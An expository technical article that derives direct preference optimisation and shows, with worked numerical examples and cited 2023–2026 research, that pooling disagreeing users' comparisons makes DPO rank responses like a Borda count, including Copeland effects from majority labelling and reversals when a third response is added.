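# How direct preference optimisation ranks responses when users disagree

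## How DPO learns from comparisons, and where different users enter

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. After its first training on very large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any document in almost any manner, so developers add a second stage that steers it towards answers people want. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so much of this second stage uses comparisons. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate scoring model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested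 it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it did at least as well as existing methods on tasks such as summarising forum posts and answering single questions.

Both methods assume mathematically that all the comparisons reflect one set of tastes. But the annotators who make the comparisons have different tastes. Some prefer short answers and others prefer thorough ones. If their choices are pooled in one dataset, DPO still produces a single ranking of responses. In the idealised case, this ranking is the same as that of a Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The disagreement enters at one line of DPO's derivation, so the derivation comes first.

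### From a reward to a loss

A policy gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so every language model is a policy. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training. A preference pair consists of a prompt, the response an annotator chose ($y_w$, for "winner") and the one the annotator did not choose ($y_l$).

Suppose for the moment that a known reward function $r(x,y)$ scores every response. Training the model simply to collect as much reward as possible tends to go wrong: the model drifts into text on which the scores are no longer accurate, or ends up giving one high-scoring answer every time. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

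$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the weight of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

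where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, namely zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So the optimal policy takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

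$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy with nonzero probabilities is then optimal for some reward. The first term on the right is that policy's implicit reward, and the remaining term is the same for every response to a given prompt.

What connects rewards to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

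$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function σ is ½ at zero and rises towards 1 as the gap grows. One derivation, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) follows, assumes that a person adds a random error to the value of each response and then picks the response with the larger total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability of picking a response is the sigmoid of its value minus the other response's value.

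Because only the difference in rewards matters, the awkward $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice entirely through the policy, and DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

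Because of this cancellation, comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a reward, since adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. This limit matters more once there is more than one kind of user.

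### A worked case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, S and T. The reference policy gives S a probability of 0.4 and T a probability of 0.6, and annotators choose S in 75 comparisons out of 100. The Bradley–Terry gap that produces a 75% preference is $\log(0.75/0.25) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of S against T by $e^{1.10/0.5} = 9$. The odds start at 4 to 6 and end at 6 to 1, so S now has a probability of about 0.86.

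During training, each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the other response down. The pair's weight is the probability that the current policy's implicit reward assigns to the opposite choice. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so the implicit rewards are all zero and every pair has weight ½. The 75 pairs that favour S therefore outweigh the 25 that oppose it. As the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, the weight of the 75 pairs shrinks. At the optimum, they have weight 0.25 each and the 25 opposing pairs have weight 0.75 each, so the two groups' total weights are equal.

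The choice of β strongly affects the final policy but does not change the fitted reward gap. With β = 1, the policy's final odds of S over T are 2 to 1. With β = 0.1, they are about 39,000 to 1, even though the data are the same and a quarter of the annotators' choices favour T. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that such aggressive optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward.

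### Where different users enter

The example doesn't show whether the 25 were the same people as the 75, judging badly, or a quarter of the population who reliably want T. The standard reading is the first, which Halpern and colleagues describe as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model the second reading by dividing the population into user types, where the members of a type share one reward function $r(y;u)$. (The prompt stays fixed from here on, so the formulas leave it out.) Each type on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model. With pooled feedback, that is, comparisons in one dataset and no record of who made which, all that anyone can observe is the average over types:

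$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma\big(r(y_1;u) - r(y_2;u)\big)\big]$$

DPO's derivation stops working at this line because the sigmoid is inside the average. The best policy for the average user depends on the average *gap*, but the labels depend on the average *sigmoid* of the gaps. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, one average does not determine the other.

Suppose half the users prefer a fully explained answer to a bare one by 4 units, and the other half prefer the bare answer by 1 unit. The average gap is 1.5 in favour of the explained answer, and a single user with that gap would choose it 82% of the time. Across both groups, however, users choose it 62.5% of the time, the average of σ(4) = 0.98 and σ(−1) = 0.27. DPO treats the labels as if they came from one person, so it fits a gap of 0.51. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, it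 makes the explained answer 2.8 times as likely as the bare one. The optimal policy for the average gap would make it 20 times as likely.

If the first group cared ten times as much, with a gap of 40 instead of 4, the average gap would rise from 1.5 to 19.5, but the pooled figure would rise only from 62.5% to 63.4%. Beyond a certain point, stronger feelings barely change the labels, because people who already chose the explanation 98% of the time have almost no room to choose it more often.

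DPO preserves the order of the two answers in this example. It always does so when there are two equally common types and a single pair of responses, because σ(a) exceeds σ(b) exactly when a exceeds b. If one type is more common than the other, the order may change. The error is small if the types nearly agree or all the gaps are small, because the sigmoid is close to a straight line around zero.

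### Why no single Bradley–Terry model fits the mixture

With two responses, a Bradley–Terry model can match any pooled percentage exactly (a gap of about 0.51 gives 62.5%), so a good fit is no evidence that the fitted gap is the average of the users' gaps. With three responses, the model usually can't match all the pooled percentages exactly.

Under a Bradley–Terry model, log odds add up along a chain because reward gaps do. If the log odds of response 2 over response 1 are $a$ and those of response 3 over response 2 are $b$, then those of response 3 over response 1 must be $a + b$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general criterion: when comparisons link all the responses, an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop.

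A medical question might get three answers. Answer 1 is bare, answer 2 adds a warning, and answer 3 adds the warning and a worked dosage example. Half the users value the warning at 3 units and the example at 0, while the other half value the example at 3 units and the warning at 0. No user dislikes what the others value, and all of them prefer answer 3 to answer 1 by 3 units.

| Comparison | Warning lovers | Example lovers | Pooled | Best single Bradley–Terry fit |
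|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 95.3% | 50% | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| 3 over 2 | 50% | 95.3% | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| 3 over 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% |

The two pooled steps have log odds of 0.98 each, so a single model that matched them would predict log odds of 1.95 for answer 3 over answer 1, or a probability of 87.6%. The true figure is 95.3%, so no set of three scores can match both the steps and this figure. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best compromise misses every row of the table by about four percentage points.

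Shirali and colleagues prove the same point with a much milder case, in which one type has rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and the other has 1, 2 and 4. The misfit there is tiny, since the two steps imply that the third response is preferred to the first 91.9% of the time and the true figure is 91.7%. So a mixture generally fits no single model, but the size of the misfit depends on how the types differ. A misfit also need not change the ranking. In the medical example, answer 3 still comes first and answer 1 last. But no single reward fully explains the data, so the fitting procedure has to produce something else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes more generally that pooling comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, and that DPO inherits the problem because an implicit reward does not determine whose preferences count.

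### Average reward as the benchmark

Shirali and colleagues propose judging DPO's ranking of responses against the average reward, which is the mean of the types' rewards weighted by each type's share of the population. Their ideal policy maximises this average minus the usual KL penalty, so it has the same closed form as before, with $\mathbb{E}_u[r(y;u)]$ in place of $r$. They want a single policy for everyone because a user's type is often unknown once the model is deployed, and because a common standard may be better than a personal one on matters of truth or safety.

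The argument for averaging starts from the fact that each user type's choices determine its reward only up to an added constant, which can differ between types. A rule that combines the types' rewards for a response into one score should therefore rank the responses the same way whatever constants are added, since no number of choices could determine them.

Many attractive rules fail this test. In the table, types A and B rate two responses, P and Q. Adding 10 to all of type A's rewards changes no one's choices.

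| | Type A | Type B | Lower of the two | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| P, with 10 added for A | 11 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 16 |
| Q, with 10 added for A | 13 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 15 |

The max–min rule, which favours the worse-off type, picks Q in the top half and P in the bottom half. So does the product, known as Nash social welfare. The sum picks P both times because adding a constant for type A changes every response's sum by the same amount.

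The general proof runs along the same lines. If the ranking survives every such shift, the comparison between two responses can depend only on the differences between their rewards, type by type. Under mild conditions, such as continuity and a rich enough set of responses, the only rules with this property rank responses as an affine combination does: a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. (An increasing function of such a sum would do equally well, since it ranks everything alike.)

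The result applies only to rules that score a response from the types' rewards for that response alone. It does not cover the Borda count, which also takes the other responses into account. Max–min could also be made usable by fixing the constants by convention. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes an "outside option" that every user values at exactly zero, which makes it meaningful to compare two types' rewards and take the lower. But this is an assumption about people that the comparisons do not supply.

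The result also doesn't determine what the weights should be. A weighted sum that gives type A ten times the weight passes the test as easily as an equally weighted one. Counting people equally is a further, moral choice. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question and allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Aouad and colleagues, who use the same benchmark, rely on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, and it is not obvious that numbers inferred from a choice between two paragraphs are utilities in that sense.

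### What a unit of reward measures

Averaging adds one person's reward units to another's, and those units measure how reliably each person chooses the better response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case of a broader model with the scale of the random error set to one. At that scale, a reward gap of 1.10 means only that the person picks the better response 75% of the time.

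People may choose inconsistently for reasons other than weak preferences. If $d$ is a person's real difference in utility between two responses and λ is their choice precision, meaning how reliably they pick the response with the higher utility, they choose the better response with probability $\sigma(\lambda d)$. The data therefore identify only the product $\lambda d$. Suppose two users have equally strong but opposite preferences. One reads carefully and picks her favourite 95% of the time, while the other labels on his phone on a train and picks his 60% of the time. The gap in Bradley–Terry rewards is 2.94 for her and 0.41 for him. Averaging these treats his noisy choices as a mild preference and strongly favours her response. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way: without further restrictions, real reward, limited attention and habitual defaults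 (such as a liking for familiar formats) can explain the same choices equally well. Aouad and colleagues touch on the ambiguity when they describe users whose choices hardly vary as those who care most strongly "or have the most informed opinion".

This objection is stronger than it might seem, because the argument for choosing averaging over max–min also counts against averaging. Max–min was rejected because its ranking depended on constants that choices do not reveal. If precision differs between people in unknown ways, choices do not reveal the scale of utility either. In the example of P and Q, halving type B's utilities and doubling type B's precision leaves every choice probability unchanged. But the sums become 3.5 for P and 4 for Q, so averaging now ranks Q above P instead of P above Q.

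One can assume that everybody has the same precision. People who choose equally reliably are then treated as having equally strong preferences, and the average is well defined. This convention is workable, and most examples in this literature adopt it, but no experiment on pairwise choices could confirm it. Even with equal precision, people's choices between two texts don't show that a gap of one unit matters as much to one person as to another.

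Average reward is best treated as a conditional benchmark. It is the right target if precision is equal, intensities compare across people and everyone counts the same. Shirali and colleagues raise further doubts, including that in some settings people may have no stable reward function to average. The benchmark's clear advantage over what DPO computes is that it depends only on the users and the responses, not on which responses the annotators happened to compare. But nobody can learn it from anonymous labels, however many they collect.

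## Why DPO's pooled ranking is a Borda count

DPO's ranking depends on how often each response wins, which we can learn from anonymous labels even though we can't learn the average reward from them. In the idealised case, a response ranks higher the more often users choose it over the other responses in the data, which is the principle of the Borda count.

### Counting wins

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours.

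| | Two people: red, green, blue | Three people: blue, red, green | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 each | 1 each | 7 |
| Blue | 0 each | 2 each | 6 |
| Green | 1 each | 0 each | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive. A defender of the Borda count could reply that nobody puts red last, while two people put blue last.

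Each point is a win in a comparison between two candidates, so one can compute the totals from pairwise choices without ever seeing a full ballot. For language models, the Borda score turns the total into an average:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Here $D$ is the sampling distribution, from which developers draw the responses they show to annotators, and $P$ is the pooled preference probability. The score is the chance that a random user prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $D$, counting a draw of $y$ itself as half a win. If all three colours are equally likely to be drawn, red scores 63%, blue 57% and green 30%. Because the score depends on $D$, adding a response, or many near-copies of one, can change the ranking of the others.

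If a user always picks the response they rank higher, the probability that they prefer $y$ to a random response is $y$'s percentile in their ranking. The Borda score of $y$ is the average of these percentiles across users. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this to explain how Borda differs from average utility. A percentile must lie between 0 and 100, so very strong feelings hardly move the score, just as they hardly move the pooled labels. In one of their examples, preference learning gives too little weight to a few low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants (US government grants for students who need financial help).

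### The proof

Write $\hat r(y)$ for DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. With unlimited data, the DPO loss becomes an average over pairs drawn independently from $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim D}\Big[P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big)\Big]$$

The formula includes every pair in both orders, so it covers both possible choices. A policy that can give any probability to any response can produce any set of implicit rewards, up to a shared constant that cancels in the differences. We can therefore minimise the loss directly over the numbers $\hat r(y)$, one response at a time.

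Take a response $y$ and one opponent $z$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$. Raising $\hat r(y)$ slightly lowers the loss from the cases in which users choose $y$ and raises the loss from those in which they choose $z$. Adding the two effects gives

$$D(y)\,D(z)\,\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

The bracket is the predicted chance that $y$ beats $z$ minus the actual chance. Summing over all opponents, dividing by $D(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

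$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = B(y)$$

So at the optimum, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. (The loss is convex in the implicit rewards, so a point where every derivative is zero is a minimum.)

The last step is to define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - \hat r(z))]$, the predicted win rate of a response with implicit reward $t$. This function is the same for every response, and it rises strictly with $t$ because the sigmoid does. Since $B(y) = f(\hat r(y))$, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher implicit reward, as the theorem states.

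The proof makes no assumption about how people choose. $P$ can come from any number of user types, and majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If all users share one reward function and follow the Bradley–Terry model, that reward solves the equation, so the Borda order matches the true order, as Shirali and colleagues note. The theorem is a concern only when users disagree.

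In the colour example, if each pair of colours is equally common, DPO reconciles the comparisons by fitting rewards of 0 for green, 1.24 for blue and 1.55 for red.

| Comparison | Share of people | Share that DPO's fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82.4% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 77.6% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each colour. Red's two actual percentages add up to 140, and so do its two predicted ones. Most people prefer blue to red, but red does much better against green than blue does, so DPO ranks red above blue.

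### From tournaments to language models

Ernst Zermelo published the equation that sets predicted wins equal to actual wins in a 1929 article on calculating tournament results. If every player plays every other player equally often, the equation implies that the estimated strengths rank players by their number of wins. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957.

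Halpern and colleagues trace this history in their 2026 survey and point out that the early versions assumed a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Pooled feedback from different user types generally breaks that assumption. The version closest to the modern theorem came in 2009, when Anderson and colleagues compared Borda voting with Zermelo's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for the reward models used in RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues adapted it to DPO in 2025.

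The result thus applies to RLHF's separate reward model as much as to DPO. An and Du (2026) conclude more generally in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training loss acts as a voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

### Order, not size or probability

The theorem concerns the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, so it does not imply that the response with the highest Borda score becomes the most likely one.

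Suppose the reference policy answers "blue" 60% of the time, "green" 30% and "red" 10%. With β = 1 and the rewards above, the trained policy answers "blue" 73% of the time, "red" 16% and "green" 11%. Red has the largest ratio of trained to reference probability, 1.65 against 1.22 for blue, but blue is still the most common answer. Red overtakes blue only if β is below about 0.17. At β = 0.1, the trained policy answers "red" 78% of the time and "blue" 22%.

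If developers draw the comparison pairs from the reference policy, which is the model before DPO training, a response's Borda score is the chance that a random user prefers it to another response sampled from that model. DPO then gives the largest probability increases to the responses with the highest scores.

The theorem also doesn't determine the sizes of the rewards. Shirali and colleagues know of no closed formula for them when users disagree. Two populations with the same Borda order can have different reward gaps and therefore produce quite different policies.

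### Independent pairs and unlimited data

The proof assumes that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from one distribution. Each response is then compared with the same mix of alternatives, so a single function $f$ works for all responses. If developers pair responses deliberately, for instance by showing annotators only the best and worst of several drafts, the mix differs from response to response.

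Consider three responses to which all users assign rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Annotators compare the second response with the third nine times as often as with the first, and never compare the first with the third. The second response wins 82% of its comparisons and the first wins 73%. DPO still ranks the first response highest, because it accounts for the strength of the responses each one was compared with. At the optimum, predicted and actual win rates still match, but a higher win rate no longer implies a higher reward.

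DPO's correction helps here because a Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly. When users disagree and no such model fits, the ranking is a compromise that depends on how often each pair of responses is compared. It may not match the Borda ranking obtained by scoring every response against the same opponents, whichever opponents are chosen.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption. With a finite dataset, the same equation holds for the recorded wins if the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, but often it has none. For example, if a response appears in only one comparison and wins it, the loss keeps falling however high that response's implicit reward rises. A larger β doesn't prevent this, because the policy can still move far enough from the reference to reach any given implicit reward. In practice, training stops before the rewards become very large, and the resulting order depends partly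 on when it stops and how the model generalises.

Unanimity can cause the same problem even with infinitely many labels. If every user always prefers one response to all the others, no finite gap is large enough. The colour example doesn't have this problem, even though everyone prefers red to green, because some people prefer green to blue and others prefer blue to red. User types that follow the Bradley–Terry model don't have it either, because they sometimes choose each response.

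### Majority votes produce a Copeland ranking

The theorem requires the raw labels, which preserve the difference between a 51% preference and a 99% preference. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects deliberately discard this difference by collecting several labels for a pair and keeping only the majority's choice.

After this step, every pairwise probability is 0 or 1, apart from ties. A response's Borda score, computed from the new labels with all responses equally likely, depends only on how many other responses it beats by majority. Ranking by that number is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats red and green by three votes to two, while red beats only green. So the ranking is now blue, red, green, whereas the raw labels gave red, blue, green. (The loss has no finite minimum in this case, because blue now wins every time, but it falls towards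 its lower limit only if the rewards are in the Copeland order.)

A response that beats every other response by majority is a Condorcet winner. Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but Borda may not. Majority voting thus changes the outcome in a way some people would consider fairer, but it also treats a three-to-two split like a unanimous verdict. It determines which of two voting rules that theorists have long debated is used, although it looks like routine data cleaning.

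Collecting one label per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners when a single evaluator labels each comparison. With only one label, the winner of each pair has all of the recorded votes. But if 60% of the population prefers one response, a single random label will favour the other 40% of the time, so the winners in the data can differ from the ones most people would choose.

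The loss function also affects which voting rule the ranking follows. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) tested a "Soft Copeland" loss, which approaches the Copeland rule in a suitable limit. This loss ranked Condorcet winners first where the Bradley–Terry loss systematically failed to. But changing the loss doesn't always change the rule. Shirali and colleagues observe that identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, uses the Borda score itself as its objective.

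### When the policy cannot score every response separately

The proof adjusts one response's implicit reward while holding the others fixed. A real language model can't do this. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects others.

This restriction can undo even the least controversial property of the Borda count, that a response everyone prefers to another ranks above it. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that for a wide class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, the fitted reward can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. This can happen because the same weights must fit all the comparisons, and a better fit on the others can outweigh misranking the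 unanimous pair.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, built a small example for DPO. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the correct ranking is response 2, then 1, then 3. All annotators share these rewards and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the data are unlimited. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policy being trained has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Its implicit rewards are therefore $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$ up to a shared constant, where $\alpha = \beta\theta$.

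With such a policy, response 3 can never come last, because its implicit reward always lies between those of the other two. DPO therefore cannot learn the correct ranking, and the pair counts determine which wrong ranking it learns.

| Pair counts | Implicit rewards of 1, 2 and 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all pairs compare 1 with 3 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| All three pairs equally common | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 2, 3, 1 |
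| Almost all pairs compare 1 with 2 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2, 3, 1 |

When comparisons of 1 with 3 dominate, DPO raises response 1 to match its true advantage over response 3. Because of the policy's form, this pushes response 2, the best one, to the bottom. With β = 1, training lowers response 2's probability from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to about 1.85. The switch happens when the pair 1 and 3 is about 3.6 times as common as each of the other pairs. When all pairs are equally common, response 2 ranks first, but the other two are still in the wrong order.

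This failure occurs with a single reward function. Everyone in the example agrees, and the Borda order is the correct order. A strange ranking from a real DPO-trained model is therefore not by itself evidence that users disagree, since limits of the model and an uneven choice of pairs could have produced it. The two causes are easy to confuse because pair counts affect the ranking in both situations.

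Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF. If the reward model has learned the true rewards, optimising the policy against it can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, however restricted the policy is. Their remedy, AuxDPO, is designed to reach the RLHF solution without a separate reward model. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers can vary only in ways that wouldn't change the RLHF solution, at least for small changes from the reference policy.

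In the three-response example, responses 1 and 2 must receive the same added number. Since only differences between rewards matter, one can write the true rewards as (1, 2, 0), which is the sum of the policy's part, (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the added numbers, (1.5, 1.5, 0). The loss can now fit every comparison perfectly, and the policy moves towards response 2 regardless of how often each pair is compared.

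Gopalan and colleagues also compared the methods on three open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The original model scored 25%, compared with 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. They also measured how often models gave the better of two responses a higher probability, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. The advantage was especially clear when they trained only a small part of the model, as one would expect if limited flexibility is the problem.

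These tests have correct answers or fixed preferred responses, so they don't measure how AuxDPO handles users who disagree. In theory, it should not help with that. Its added variables let the loss reach the best unrestricted fit, and with pooled feedback that fit has the Borda ranking. AuxDPO would then bring the policy closer to the one RLHF would produce from a Borda-ranked reward, not the one it would produce from the average reward.

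### Who or what labels the pairs

The "random user" in the Borda score is the source of the labels, which may not be a person. Gopalan and colleagues describe preference training as steering a model towards what humans "or carefully calibrated annotator models" prefer. UltraFeedback, their main training set, consists of feedback from AI systems. For other runs, they used the MMLU-Pro answer key to make preference pairs, with the correct answer as the chosen response and a wrong answer as the rejected one.

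Under the same conditions, the theorem holds for any labeller, but its implications depend on where the labels come from. If one AI judge scores all the responses consistently, the Borda order is the judge's own order. If developers pool verdicts from several judges, or from one judge following several sets of instructions, each judge or set of instructions takes the place of a user type, and DPO ranks the responses by a Borda count across them. If the labels come from an answer key, there are no differing tastes to aggregate.

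Using an AI judge doesn't remove the conflict between people, because someone has to decide what the judge should prefer. Halpern and colleagues point out that in Constitutional AI, where a model judges responses by a written list of principles, the list itself comes from combining different people's views. If developers train a judge on pooled human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then in the idealised case its scores rank responses by their Borda scores among those people. A DPO model trained on the judge's labels learns the same order, even though its own training data contains no human labels.

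## A third response reverses the order of two others

A response's Borda score depends on its wins against every other response in the data, so a response that is nobody's favourite can determine which of two others DPO ranks first. Shirali and colleagues give a small example.

### The example

Two user types, A and B, are equally common, and both follow the Bradley–Terry model. At first there are only two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Developers then add $y_3$, which neither type likes best.

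| Reward | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ (added) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Average reward ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$ both before and after the third response is added, because a response's average depends only on its own rewards. DPO also ranks $y_2$ first before the addition, but by a small margin, because each user type picks its favourite more than 99% of the time and so the pooled labels are almost evenly split.

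| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Pooled | DPO's fit to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ over $y_2$ | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| $y_1$ over $y_3$ | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| $y_2$ over $y_3$ | 26.9% | 99.9% | 63.4% | 71.5% |

With two responses, the Borda scores are 0.499 for $y_1$ and 0.501 for $y_2$. With three, all equally likely to be drawn, they are

$$B(y_1) = \frac{0.5 + 0.498 + 0.857}{3} \approx 0.62, \qquad B(y_2) = \frac{0.5 + 0.502 + 0.634}{3} \approx 0.55$$

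and $y_3$ scores 0.34. The order of $y_1$ and $y_2$ has reversed. Type A prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$, so the new comparisons let type A vote against $y_2$ a second time. Type B likes $y_3$ least, so it has no similar way to vote against $y_1$. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and that fits this case: $y_1$ is everyone's first or second choice, while $y_2$ is type A's last.

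DPO's implicit rewards follow from the condition that each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If all three pairs are equally common, then

$$\sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2) + \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_3) = 1.354, \qquad \sigma(\hat r_2 - \hat r_1) + \sigma(\hat r_2 - \hat r_3) = 1.136$$

Setting $\hat r_3 = 0$ gives $\hat r_1 \approx 1.24$ and $\hat r_2 \approx 0.92$. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives every available response the same probability.

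| | DPO, two responses | DPO, three responses | Best policy for average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 47.9% | 96.0% | 0.7% |
| $y_2$ | 52.1% | 4.0% | 99.3% |
| $y_3$ | – | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Adding $y_3$ changes the last column by a negligible amount. Under DPO, it raises $y_1$ from slightly less than half of the outputs to nearly all of them, even though $y_3$ itself appears only about four times in a million. A larger β makes the shift smaller (with β = 1 the three probabilities are 50%, 36% and 14%) but doesn't restore the original order.

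The reversal can occur even when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are not nearly tied. Type B could make up as much as 57% of the population and DPO would still rank $y_1$ first, even though a clear majority would prefer $y_2$ and its average reward would be more than one unit higher. The reward of $y_3$ can also vary widely. If both types give it the same reward, any value between about −3.6 and 4.4 puts $y_1$ first. Below that range, both types almost always reject $y_3$, so comparisons with it hardly distinguish the other two. Above it, type B chooses $y_3$ over $y_1$ too often for $y_1$ to rank first.

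### Three conditions called IIA

Shirali and colleagues call the reversal a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). At least three requirements are called IIA, and a DPO-trained policy can satisfy one of them even though the training procedure violates the other two.

The economist Kenneth Arrow stated his version around 1950, for rules that turn individual rankings into a social ranking. In it, the options stay fixed while people's opinions change. If everyone ranks $y_1$ against $y_2$ as before, the social ranking of those two must not change, whatever people now think of $y_3$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* describe this as consistency from one profile, or set of individual rankings, to the next. DPO can violate this condition even when all three responses stay in the data. If both types give $y_3$ a reward of −5, DPO ranks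 $y_2$ first. If both then come to like $y_3$ better and give it a reward of 2, DPO ranks $y_1$ first, although nobody has changed their mind about $y_1$ or $y_2$.

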